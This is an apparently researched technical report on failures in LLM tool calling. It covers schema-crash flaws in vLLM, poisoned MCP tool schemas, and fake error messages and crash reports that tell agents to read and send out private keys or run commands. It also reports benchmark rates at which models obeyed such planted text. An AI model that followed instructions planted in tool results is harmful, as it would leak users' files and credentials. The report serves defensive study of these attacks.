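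vLLM's current code leaves "yes" as text if it can't convert it to a boolean. The tool server then receives a string where its schema requires true or false and can return an error that the model can act on. Keeping the original text preserves the evidence that something was wrong, whereas the conversion to false destroys it.

### How one invalid schema stops the server for everyone

Inference servers also use schemas to control what a model writes in the first place, a method called constrained decoding, guided decoding or structured output. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the original probability of a permitted token *t*, its new probability is

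```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u)
```

Suppose the model is filling in the number of passengers and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "two", 0.3 to "2" and 0.1 to "3". The schema requires an integer, which rules out "two" and raises the probabilities of "2" and "3" to 0.75 and 0.25.

To find the permitted tokens quickly, the server first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. vLLM's default library for this is XGrammar, according to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache*. Because callers supply the schemas, the compiler must handle untrusted input.

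In May 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws in this part of the software:

- CVE-2025-48942 concerned invalid JSON schemas. In the example in Corgea's *vLLM DOS*, a single extra letter in the type name "string" shuts down the server.
- CVE-2025-48943 concerned invalid regular expressions, which callers can use in place of a schema, as OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (2025) explains.
- CVE-2025-48944 concerned two fields in a tool schema. According to OSV's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025), an unknown `type` or a `pattern` with an unclosed bracket was enough to crash the server. The person who reported it also tried to run code through the `pattern` field, without success.

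Each crash took only one request. Anyone could have caused the first by accident with a typing error.

The error trace that Corgea reproduces shows why other users lost service too. vLLM compiled the schema in a background thread so that other requests did not have to wait. When XGrammar raised an exception there, Python stored it and raised it again when the scheduler retrieved the result. The scheduler runs a continuous loop that selects which requests the model works on next. An inference engine processes many users' requests together to use its hardware efficiently, so they all depend on this loop. Nothing in the loop caught the exception, so vLLM shut down.

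The code that had received the bad request was by then waiting for an answer, and the exception never reached it, so it couldn't report to the caller that the schema was invalid. In the tool schema case, all later callers received internal server errors until someone restarted the worker, the process that runs the model.

Miggo's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg* describes the fix for the first flaw. vLLM now tries out the schema while validating the request. If XGrammar raises an exception, vLLM converts it into an ordinary validation error and can reject that one request or use another decoding method. All three advisories point to the same code change, but they classify the flaws differently. The entry for regular expressions uses CWE-248 (uncaught exception), while the entry for tool schemas uses CWE-20 (improper input validation). Only CWE-248 belongs to OWASP's category for mishandled exceptional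 conditions, so a count based on that category would include the regular expression flaw and omit the tool schema flaw.

### Schemas that a trial run cannot make safe

Trying out a schema early only helps if the library fails with an exception. Some schemas make it crash outright, and others keep it busy or slowly use up memory:

- Recursion. A grammar rule may refer to itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-57809* describes how XGrammar could follow such rules without end until the process crashed. Its developers fixed this in version 0.1.21, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57809* (2025) records. Deeply nested rules could still crash it until version 0.1.32, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026). The inference engine llama.cpp had uncontrolled recursion in its own schema converter, listed in Debian's *CVE-2026-52130*.
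- Size. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) concerns an optimiser that XGrammar's developers introduced in version 0.1.23. It processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters so slowly that an attacker could tie up a server. They repaired it in the next version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17501* (2026) reports that input to llama.cpp's converter could use up resources, and that the proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance in late July.
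- Accumulation. XGrammar stored every compiled grammar in memory for reuse and set no limit. As GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Xgrammar package* explains, an attacker could fill the memory with many small requests, each with a new schema. A limit on the size of a single schema would not have prevented this.

The recursive and deeply nested grammars cause a segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a process for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. A Python exception handler cannot catch this fault, so a server can keep running only if it compiles the schema in a separate process or rejects deep nesting before passing the schema to the library.

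Regular expressions are resource-intensive for a different reason. A compiler may have to write out every repetition in a pattern, and nested repetitions multiply. If a pattern repeats a letter up to 50 times inside two more repetitions of up to 50 each, it describes up to 50³ = 125,000 positions. Two more levels bring this to 312.5 million, although the pattern still fits on one line.

vLLM can work with several grammar libraries. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports that it passed callers' regular expressions to XGrammar and another library, Outlines, with no time limit. The code for Outlines did check patterns first, but only for features it could not support. It did not estimate how much work a pattern would cause, so patterns with nested repetitions passed, and according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55574* one request could hang a worker indefinitely. vLLM's developers fixed this in version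 0.24.0.

The earlier fix did not cover a third library, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) calls this a "missed sibling" of the earlier flaw. vLLM already had a function that compiled regular expressions with a time limit, but the code for this library did not use it until version 0.26.0. Similarly, some of vLLM's code had not used its filter for memory addresses in error messages.

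### Instructions hidden in a schema

Software can also pass data it does not recognise to the next program. This can cause failures even without an attacker. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some failures of the model Kimi K2 to empty messages, which vLLM had converted from strings into lists. The template that assembles the model's prompt expected a string, and it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets, instead of stopping with an error.

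A tool schema usually goes to the language model, which reads all of it as text, whereas a validator checks only the fields it knows. An attacker who controls a tool server can therefore put instructions for the model anywhere in the schema. Earlier work on such attacks had concentrated on the tool's description. In *Poison everywhere*, a report for the security company CyberArk, Kosman (2025) tested four other places in the schema and named the method full-schema poisoning.

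Kosman altered the MCP Python SDK so that a simple calculator tool announced a manipulated schema, then used the tool in Cursor:

| Place of the instruction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The type of a parameter | Cursor rejected the schema as invalid. | Failure |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the call because it contained an unknown parameter. | Partial success |
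| An undeclared field called `extra` | Cursor accepted the schema, and the model followed the instruction. | Success |
| The name of a parameter | Cursor accepted the schema, and the model acted on the name alone. | Success |

In the last test, the tool's description was an ordinary sentence about adding numbers, but the parameter's name indicated that it should hold the contents of a private SSH key.

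The results largely follow from the rules of JSON Schema. It permits only seven type names, so a sentence in the `type` field makes the schema invalid, and a strict client will detect the error. The list of required parameters may contain any string, even one that matches no declared parameter. JSON Schema also allows almost any parameter name, as well as unknown fields, which validators normally ignore. A client that correctly validates every schema against the standard could therefore still accept three of the four attacks.

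Cursor stopped the attack on the required list with an extra check, but only after the model had tried to obey. If an instruction makes the model read a private file first, the file's contents are already in the conversation when the client blocks the call. Another tool could then send them out. Kosman points out that MCP does not require clients to check types as strictly as Cursor did, so another client might have let more of the attacks through.

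The tests show that the attacks can work, but not how often. Kosman reports one result for each place tested, all in Cursor, and both the editor and the models it uses have changed since May 2025. The underlying problem remains because a model needs to read parameter names to supply their values.

Kosman recommends that clients accept only known schema structures and reject unexpected fields. This would stop the attack through `extra` and is easy to implement, since a client can delete fields that neither JSON Schema nor MCP defines. It wouldn't stop an attack through a parameter name. Kosman also recommends scanning names and default values for hidden instructions, but an attacker can choose a name that looks harmless. A request for an account number may be legitimate in a bank's payment tool but not in a calculator, and a filter that examines one field at a time cannot distinguish the two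 cases.

### Rejecting undeclared arguments and faulty tools

By default, JSON Schema accepts arguments that a schema does not mention. Suppose `passengers` is optional and defaults to one, and a model booking for a family of three writes `passangers: 3`. The misspelled argument passes validation, and the tool ignores it and books only one seat. Setting `additionalProperties` to false makes the validator reject the call, so the model can correct the spelling.

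The setting would also have helped in the earlier example of the refund tool with a hidden `approval_level`. A server that checks outsiders' calls against the public schema and forbids undeclared arguments rejects the hidden parameter before it reaches the tool's own code.

The Model Context Protocol recommends schemas that reject undeclared arguments only for tools that take no parameters. Even for those tools, it permits a schema that accepts any object, and the specification uses one in its example of a parameterless tool that lists users. The examples with parameters, including one that runs database queries, also permit undeclared arguments. Programmers tend to copy examples, so many servers probably do the same.

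One reason for restraint may be that `additionalProperties` is awkward to use. It applies only to the object where it appears, so every nested object needs its own. If a schema combines several smaller ones, the setting in one rejects parameters that the others declare. Later versions of JSON Schema have `unevaluatedProperties` for this case. Neither keyword affects extra fields in the schema itself, so neither would have stopped Kosman's `extra` field.

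MCP is stricter about schemas that misuse `x-mcp-header`. A server adds this marker to a parameter to tell the client to copy the parameter's value into an HTTP header, so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. Among other rules, the header's name must not be empty, must be unique regardless of case, and must not contain line breaks, which could let a malicious server insert its own headers into the client's request.

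If a tool breaks these rules, a client that uses MCP's standard web connection must remove it from the list of available tools and should log a warning with the tool's name and the reason. According to the specification, this keeps one malformed definition from blocking the use of other tools. In vLLM, one malformed schema stopped every user's work. However, the model gets no information about the removed tool, so it may tell a traveller that it cannot book flights, and only someone who reads the client's log can find out why.

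### What constrained decoding does not guarantee

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls, which seems better than repairing or rejecting them. But it guarantees only the form of the output, so the model can still generate a call for a flight on a date that has passed. A valid string can also contain a file name, a web address or code, so constrained decoding would not have made `eval` safe.

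Constrained decoding is only as strict as the schema. If a parameter has no declared type, the grammar has to permit any JSON value there. If the output reaches its length limit before the model closes the last bracket, it is invalid despite the constraint.

Constraining a tool call to a schema can hide missing information. Suppose the schema requires a passport number that the user has not provided. Without the constraint, the model might request the number, but once it has begun a constrained call, it must fill the field, and an invented number of the right length passes every format check. The schema's author can reduce this risk by also permitting `null`, so that the model can leave the value empty and the server can request it.

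### The dispute over tolerant parsing

Programmers who write parsers that guess at the meaning of malformed input can cite a respected precedent. In his 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel advised implementers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Independent groups were writing software from imperfect specifications, so a computer that rejected every slightly irregular message could have communicated with very few others.

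Researchers in language-theoretic security object that when a program tolerates malformed input, nobody can be sure what it accepts. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) proposes that programmers define valid input as a formal language, and that a program check the entire input against that definition before acting on any part of it. The Qwen3-Coder parser instead tried one interpretation after another until one raised no exception.

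These researchers also warn about parsers that read the same input differently. If a tool call contains `"passengers": 1` and later `"passengers": 9`, Python's standard JSON library keeps the last value, while some other parsers keep the first. A security filter that keeps the first value could approve a booking for one person, and a server that keeps the last could then book nine seats. This mismatch would not occur if both parsers were strict and rejected duplicate keys.

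Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023) that if receivers quietly accept a faulty message, its sender has no reason to fix the fault. More software comes to depend on the fault, and eventually every new program has to imitate it. They accept that some readings of Postel's advice have served the internet well, but think people who actively maintain a protocol should report errors instead of working around them, and should clarify the specification.

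This argument applies to language models with some differences. A model does not learn permanently from a rejected call, and the operator of an inference server usually can't retrain it, which favours tolerance. But a model can often correct a call within seconds if it receives a clear error, which a network program in 1980 could not do. Rejection is therefore less disruptive for tool calls than it was for the systems Postel had in mind, as long as the error reaches the model.

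Some repairs seem defensible even to a strict reader. Models that write calls as Python expressions often put a literal line break inside a quoted string, which Python does not allow. The vLLM documentation describes code that replaces the line break with its escaped form, because the parser would otherwise drop the call. Unlike turning "yes" into false, this repair preserves the argument's value and follows the only plausible reading of the call.

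Any repair to a malformed tool call should come before the call is checked or approved. If a later program repairs a call that the host has already shown to the user, the tool may carry out something the user did not approve.

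## Error text that a model follows as an instruction

### Why hosts show errors to models

A language model that isn't told why its tool call failed tends to repeat the call. In August 2025, fredericbarthelet described an example in Cursor, where a user asks for a flight and gives a day and a month but no year. The model typically picks a date in 2024, and the server rejects the call with a protocol error containing only the text "Invalid params". The model doesn't receive even this message, and it repeats the request three times.

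SEP-1303, fredericbarthelet's proposal to report such rejections as tool execution errors, lets the model read that the date must be in the future and correct the year. The proposal now has final status. Its claim that this will lead to more completed tasks and fewer repeated calls is plausible, but it offers no measurements beyond the example from Cursor. It explains why existing software will keep working but does not discuss security.

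The change also creates a security risk. A tool execution error lets the server put free text in the model's context just when the model needs a fix and will probably try the one suggested. A bare error code gives the server little influence over what the model writes next. The advice to use a future date is itself an instruction from the server. A model must follow some of this advice to benefit from SEP-1303, but if it always does, whoever writes the error can control it.

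### A false error step by step

Kosman, whose tests of poisoned schemas also appeared in May 2025, demonstrated the false-error attack with a calculator tool whose description looked harmless. The attack went as follows:

1. The model calls the calculator to add two numbers.
2. The calculator returns a text that reads like an error. According to this text, the addition can't proceed without the contents of a private file.
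3. The model reads the file with a tool from a different server.
4. The model calls the calculator again and puts the file's contents in a free-text parameter.
5. The calculator returns the correct sum.

The calculator's server had no access to the user's files, and MCP is designed to keep servers isolated from each other. But the model could use both tools, so it passed the data from one server to the other. It acted as a confused deputy, as Triton did when it opened its own private memory to an outsider. The theft also looks like a successful recovery, because the user sees the correct sum and the log shows a failed call followed by a corrected one.

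In another version of the attack, the false error comes from an outside service rather than from the tool itself. Kosman wrote a short weather tool that sends a date to the service and returns whatever the service replies. The service replies with the false error, and the model repeats the request with a private key appended to the date. In the sample code, the service rejects a request that contains only a date and answers a longer one with a fixed temperature.

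Neither tool in these demonstrations sets the `isError` flag. The weather service reports a failure with an HTTP status code, but the tool ignores the code and passes the text on as an ordinary result. The calculator also returns its false error as an ordinary string. Only the wording identifies either text as an error, so a host that applied extra checks only to flagged results would miss both.

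A stricter date parameter would have stopped the weather service from getting the key this way. The tool declares the date as a string of any length. If it had checked for a month and a day before contacting the service, it would have rejected the call. This protection is narrow because the model has already read the key by then, and the false error could have contained an instruction to send the key through an email tool instead. The calculator's owner is the attacker and would not add such a check.

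Kosman showed that both versions can work but did not measure how often they do.

### Why inspecting the tool does not reveal the attack

People who review a tool before installing it can read its description, its schema and perhaps its source code. The calculator's source code contains the false error, so a careful reviewer would find it. But the owner of a remote server doesn't have to publish its code and can change it after the review.

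Reviewing the weather tool's code would not reveal the false error, because the error exists only on the outside service's computer. The service can withhold it until requests look like they come from a real deployment, so a tester who receives accurate weather reports for a week would reasonably approve the tool. The same risk applies to any tool that forwards text from a service its author doesn't control, which includes a large share of useful tools.

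Kosman therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs. Suspicious signs include a tool that asks for sensitive information, an unexpected tool call right after an error, and an unusual amount of data in a tool's output. The second sign is ambiguous because a model may also make a new call to recover from a genuine error. For example, a model that has requested a nonexistent note should next list the existing notes. A monitor would have to judge whether the new call fits the task, which is easy when a model asked to add numbers tries to access a private key but much harder when a booking tool requests a passport number.

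### False errors in MCP Security Bench

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often false errors succeed. Their attacker owns an MCP server that the user has connected, but cannot change the model or the user's request. They collected 304 working tools from a public directory and wrote 65 user tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They altered legitimate tools to make 405 attack tools and combined these with six harmful goals, such as changing a phone number in a file or stopping a running process. This gave 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. Seven of the types combine two methods.

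The false errors are crude. Each replaces the tool's real answer with a fixed order to strictly obey the instructions that follow, and then the harmful task. A better-disguised error might succeed more often.

The benchmark runs real tools and scores an attack by the state of the workspace afterwards, such as whether the phone number has changed. An attack counts as failed if the model only promises to comply. It also counts as failed if the model tries to comply but makes a mistake, so the figures for weak models may overstate their resistance to attack.

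The table compares false errors with user impersonation, in which the tool's response is worded as a message from the user about a more urgent task. The last column gives the share of user tasks that the model completed across all the attacks.

| Model | False error succeeded | User impersonation succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 65.57% | 86.37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 68.62% | 51.15% |
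| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.90% | 46.89% | 73.92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 91.80% | 71.96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 63.93% | 60.98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 34.14% | 32.52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 35.08% | 34.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 7.54% | 32.14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 42.95% | 37.49% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.33% | 84.33% |
| Average | 39.21% | 45.69% | 56.50% |

User impersonation worked better on average, but false errors worked better on four of the ten models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. An operator who knows only the averages could therefore guard against the attack that works less well on their model.

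In these tests, the altered tool was the only one that could do the job. Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks in which the legitimate tool remained available. False errors succeeded in 14.62% of cases when the malicious tool only had a similar name, and in 30.38% when its description also called it the best tool in the world. Much of the drop from the earlier tests must come from models that picked the legitimate tool and never saw the error, but the attack is still harder when a legitimate tool is available.

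### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A false-error attack needs the model to read a file, retain its contents and write them somewhere else, so a model that makes mistakes in ordinary tool calls will also make them during an attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks and was also the easiest to attack.

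GPT-5 completed almost as many user tasks but followed almost no false errors. False errors succeeded against it 1.31% of the time, which would fit 4 successes in 305 attempts. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between completed tasks and successful false errors is 0.87 for the other nine models but only 0.48 when GPT-5 is included. Ten models are too few to give either correlation much weight.

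Model size is also a poor guide to how often a model follows false errors. Qwen3 8B followed them far more often than the larger Qwen3 30B. The 8B model also completed more user tasks, so the result fits the claim if "stronger" means better at these tasks, but not if it means larger.

Most likely, skill with tools makes an attack possible, and something else, probably training, determines whether the model complies. GPT-5's resistance was also narrow. It followed harmful instructions in a tool's description in 48.85% of cases, and when a malicious tool asked for information it did not need, such as the model's name, GPT-5 supplied it in 98.75% of cases. The result on false errors shows that a capable model can resist them, but it does not show that GPT-5 was safe to use with a malicious server.

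### A filter that blocks suspicious calls

The benchmark also tested a defence called MCIP, which uses a small Llama-based language model trained on conversations that contain risky behaviour. The model is meant to detect and block such behaviour when the agent uses tools. Averaged over the ten models and all 12 attack types, attack success fell from 40.35% to 28.69% with MCIP. The share of completed user tasks also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. Zhang and colleagues give no separate result for false errors.

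They combine the two effects in one score by multiplying the share of completed tasks by the share of failed attacks. For GPT-5 without the filter this gives:

```
0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717) = 0.530
```

With the filter, GPT-5's score fell to 0.467. Attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the model completed 70.11% of its tasks, down from 84.33%. Qwen3 8B gained the most, because the filter halved the rate of successful attacks and the model completed only a few fewer tasks. The average score over all ten models rose by 1.18 points on a scale of 100, but three models' scores fell.

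Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. The score gives a leaked key much the same weight as an unfinished search for hiking trails, which few operators would do. For an agent with access to payment systems, a 7.59-point drop in completed tasks might be acceptable in exchange for an 11.66-point drop in successful attacks. But attacks would still succeed more than a quarter of the time, so the filter is not enough on its own.

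Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the modest result applies directly to false errors. The tool's schema is legitimate and the harmful text appears only after the call, so a check made before the call cannot detect it. The filter also blocked some arguments that a tool required but that were not necessary, and the calls failed because those arguments were missing.

### The same instruction in an error and in an ordinary result

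An attacker can put an instruction in any text that a tool returns, but presenting it as an error seems to make the model more likely to follow it. In the benchmark, false errors succeeded in 39.21% of cases on average, compared with 20% for instructions hidden in an ordinary document that the model retrieved.

The comparison is weak, however. The document contained the answer the user wanted, such as a museum's opening hours, but the false error did not. The wording also differed, and the rates for documents are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 attempts per model. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, following 30% of the instructions in documents and 1.31% of those in false errors.

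Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, tested this more directly on newer models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model acted as a programmer's assistant with five tools, including a source code search tool that belonged to the attacker. This tool returned a false error containing an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address before trying again. For comparison, three other messages were successful search results that contained an instruction to send an email.

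They report that the error tripled the success rate, from 16.7% to 50%, but these percentages come from only 16 responses. Models complied in 2 of 12 cases when the message was a successful result (both Qwen3-Coder) and in 2 of 4 when it was the original error (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1). If the form of the message made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in four. Qwen3-Coder did the opposite, complying with two of the three successful results and refusing the error.

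Patel and Pai then altered the error in many ways, kept the versions that worked best and altered those again. For each model, they found a version that succeeded. Across all versions, GLM-5.1 complied with 26 of 39, Qwen3-Coder with 26 of 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 11 of 40 and GPT-5.5 with 9 of 39. This shows that recent models can follow false errors. It is little evidence that errors work better than successful results, because Patel and Pai did not refine the successful results in the same way. An attacker who did might also have found a version that worked for each model.

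The example instructions also differed in content and in the reason given, although Patel and Pai describe the instructions as identical. The successful result contains a request to send the search results somewhere "for indexing", while the error contains a request for a list of the user's files as a condition of trying again.

One alteration, a sentence added to the end of the message, worked on all four models. The sentence promised automatic recovery once the model had taken the requested step, and adding it put the harmful instruction in the middle of the message. Patel and Pai attribute the result to the instruction's position, but the promise may have mattered more.

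In a smaller experiment in the same work, which came closer to a fair comparison, Patel and Pai gave GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same instructions as either structured error data or plain text and read the models' reasoning. In 53% of the cases with structured errors, GLM-5.1's reasoning treated the instruction as a necessary step of the procedure. With plain text, it never did so and sometimes called the request suspicious. The result is only weak evidence that the form matters, because there were 15 observations per model in each condition. The experiment also compared two ways of presenting an error, so it doesn't show whether an error is more persuasive than a successful result.

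To settle that, an experiment would have to keep the instruction and its place in the message the same while independently varying whether the text reports a failure, whether `isError` is true, and whether the tool has withheld the answer. Each of the eight combinations would need about 80 trials per model to reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 40% one. MCP has servers set `isError` on every tool execution error, but none of the experiments above varied the flag, so its effect on a model's behaviour remains unknown.

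Patel and Pai also tried their messages on two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both refused and warned that the message was an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit safeguards in the products and the instruction files in the test project. Both products could also search the source code with their own tools, so the failure of the attacker's tool did not stop them from finishing the task. The safeguards, instruction files and search tools all differed from the earlier tests, so it is unclear which caused the refusals. The result is consistent with MCP Security Bench, though, where false errors did less damage when a legitimate tool was available.

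### Fake crash reports in Sentry

Coding agents also read errors that didn't come from their own tool calls. Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from their software. A developer can connect Sentry to an agent through MCP and ask the agent to fix the open problems. The agent's call to Sentry succeeds and returns the errors as its result. Because the user asked for fixes, a model that carries out one suggested in the error text appears to be doing its job.

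Outsiders can write some of these errors. A website that reports crashes from its visitors' browsers has to include a key for sending the reports, and anyone can read this key in the page's source code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use such a key to submit an invented crash to Sentry, an error-tracking service. The fake report contains a section that imitates Sentry's own advice and recommends a command. When the agent investigates the crash, it runs the command with the developer's permissions, which could expose private source code and access keys for cloud services.

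Sentry's MCP server only retrieves the report, so it would look harmless if reviewed by itself. The agent runs the command through its separate access to the command line. Likewise, neither Kosman's calculator nor the file reader could have leaked the key alone.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations. That figure appears to count organisations whose keys accepted invented reports, as they are meant to, so it does not show how many let an agent read the reports and run commands. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its reports, while TechSpective (2026) refers to agents at more than 100 organisations.

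The company behind these figures specialises in securing AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The mechanism is simple enough to be credible without the figures, and Sentry did not deny it.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Its position is understandable, because the reports have to come from strangers' browsers and a real crash report may contain any text. TechSpective reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also accept error reports through public keys, so moving to another service might not help.

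Codex resisted Patel and Pai's false error but, according to Tenet, followed fake crash reports. Differences between the attacks could explain this. Patel and Pai's error contained an instruction to email an unknown address, which has little to do with searching source code. The fake crash reports contained a command that would supposedly diagnose the crash. Running it fits a request to fix crashes, and developers run such commands every day.

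### Instructions planted in cloud logs

An attacker can also plant instructions in logs, and may not need a key to do so. If a user's input causes an exception, the program typically logs the input with the error. Anyone who can cause such an exception can therefore write part of the log, perhaps by typing an instruction into a form field that expects a date. An agent that later investigates the failure reads that instruction among genuine log entries.

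*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with 32 harmful texts in logs and reports from Amazon's cloud service. Some were obvious, while others imitated company procedures and cited invented document numbers. Eight models each investigated every text five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted every dangerous command before it ran. Each model also completed 50 trials on ten harmless logs, to show how it behaves without an attack.

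The table gives the results when the model was prompted to investigate and fix problems. The first column of figures counts trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly.

| Model | Planted command | 95% interval | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 88.1% | 2% |
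| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models often recognised the attack, and neither issued any planted command that would have run an attacker's program. But recognising an attack did not guarantee resisting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 71.9% of trials and never copied a planted command, yet it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials, which it never did with harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noticed a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address and issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a live system if the test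 software had not intercepted it.

Disguising the instruction made models much more likely to follow it. In five trials of each text, GPT-4o never followed an obvious one but always followed one that cited an invented procedure. Devstral 2's stated reason for its command was that the logs documented the solution.

*LogJack* has limitations that could make its results too high or too low. Shah wrote all the texts by hand and identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns, which may miss some dangerous commands and flag some harmless ones. The agents could also issue any command, while a company might give its own agent read-only access.

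The task also affects how well planted text works. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) put instructions in security logs and gave GPT-4o-mini 200 logs per condition. The model was much more vulnerable when it summarised the logs than when it classified them or proposed a response. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions had no effect, and the most effective attack on classification assigned the model a different role. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the ranking of attacks may not hold for newer ones.

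### Prompts and filters against planted text

Shah repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to report their findings and not to execute any fixes. Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but every other model fell below 2%. In Tenet's tests, by contrast, coding agents ran the planted command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

The difference may arise because a ban on executing fixes covers every command, wherever the idea for it came from, while an order to ignore untrusted data requires the model to work out which data are untrusted. The fake crash report imitates Sentry's advice so that the model will find this difficult. However, the ban also makes the agent useless to a developer who wants it to fix a crash.

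Of the 32 harmful texts, Microsoft's prompt injection filter detected one, Google's detected none, and an open-source classifier detected one but also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results. The filters that did inspect them all detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log entries. Timestamps and service names had apparently made the instructions look like routine operations. When Shah reported the gap to Google, the company replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around safety filters.

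Some of the harmless logs were reports of past incidents that listed the steps an operator had already taken. An agent that repeats those steps can damage a working system, and no injection filter could prevent this, because the logs are genuine. Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of its trials with harmless logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%.

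## When a security check itself returns an error

A security check sometimes gives no usable answer because the service that performs it is down, responds too late or returns something unreadable. The program that requested the check must still either allow or refuse the operation. Allowing it is called failing open, and refusing it is called failing closed. OWASP's 2025 category for mishandled exceptional conditions lists failing open as a weakness, but it is a defensible choice for some operations.

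### Fail-safe defaults

The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under its principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it.

One reason for the principle is that the designers of a large system will forget some of the things they should protect. If the system refuses access by default, nobody can reach what the designers forgot. The other reason is that refusing by default makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an airline keeps a list of staff who may issue refunds, and a bug makes the program read the list as empty. Nobody can issue a refund, and somebody will soon complain. If the airline instead lists the people who may not issue refunds, the same bug lets everyone issue them, and nothing looks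 wrong in ordinary use.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about access rules also applies to services that time out, because a check that fails open looks just like one that works. Content filters are especially prone to this problem because they search for reasons to refuse, so a filter that never ran can easily lead to the same result as one that found nothing.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. They also counted preventing authorised people from using a system as a security violation, which is exactly what a check does when it fails closed on a legitimate request. (For electric door locks, "fail-safe" has the opposite meaning. Such a lock opens when the power fails, so that people can escape a fire.)

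### How a program fails open by accident

Programs often fail open although nobody decided that they should. In this simplified example, the booking server asks a policy service whether a caller may issue a refund:

```python
def may_refund(caller, amount):
    try:
        if not policy.permits(caller, amount):
            return False
    except Exception as e:
        log(e)
    return True
```

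If the policy service is down, `permits` raises an exception. The handler logs it, and the program continues to the last line, which permits the refund. The programmer meant that line for callers who had passed the check, but callers whom nobody checked reach it too. The corrected version permits a refund only if the service explicitly answers yes:

```python
def may_refund(caller, amount):
    try:
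        return policy.permits(caller, amount) is True
    except Exception as e:
        log(e)
        return False
```

The comparison with `True` is needed because Python treats almost any non-empty value as true, including the text "error".

The faulty pattern also appears in sample code in LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and language models, and a guardrail is a filter that inspects those requests or the model's responses. The sample guardrail looks for suspicious file paths in a tool call's arguments. If the arguments fail to parse as JSON, it ignores the exception and returns "NONE", which lets the call proceed. This is harmless if the tool also rejects the malformed arguments, but other software may repair them after the check. Returning "BLOCKED" from the exception handler would fix the example.

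A default value can have the same effect. A program that starts with `allowed = true` and changes this only when a rule matches will allow everything if the rules fail to load.

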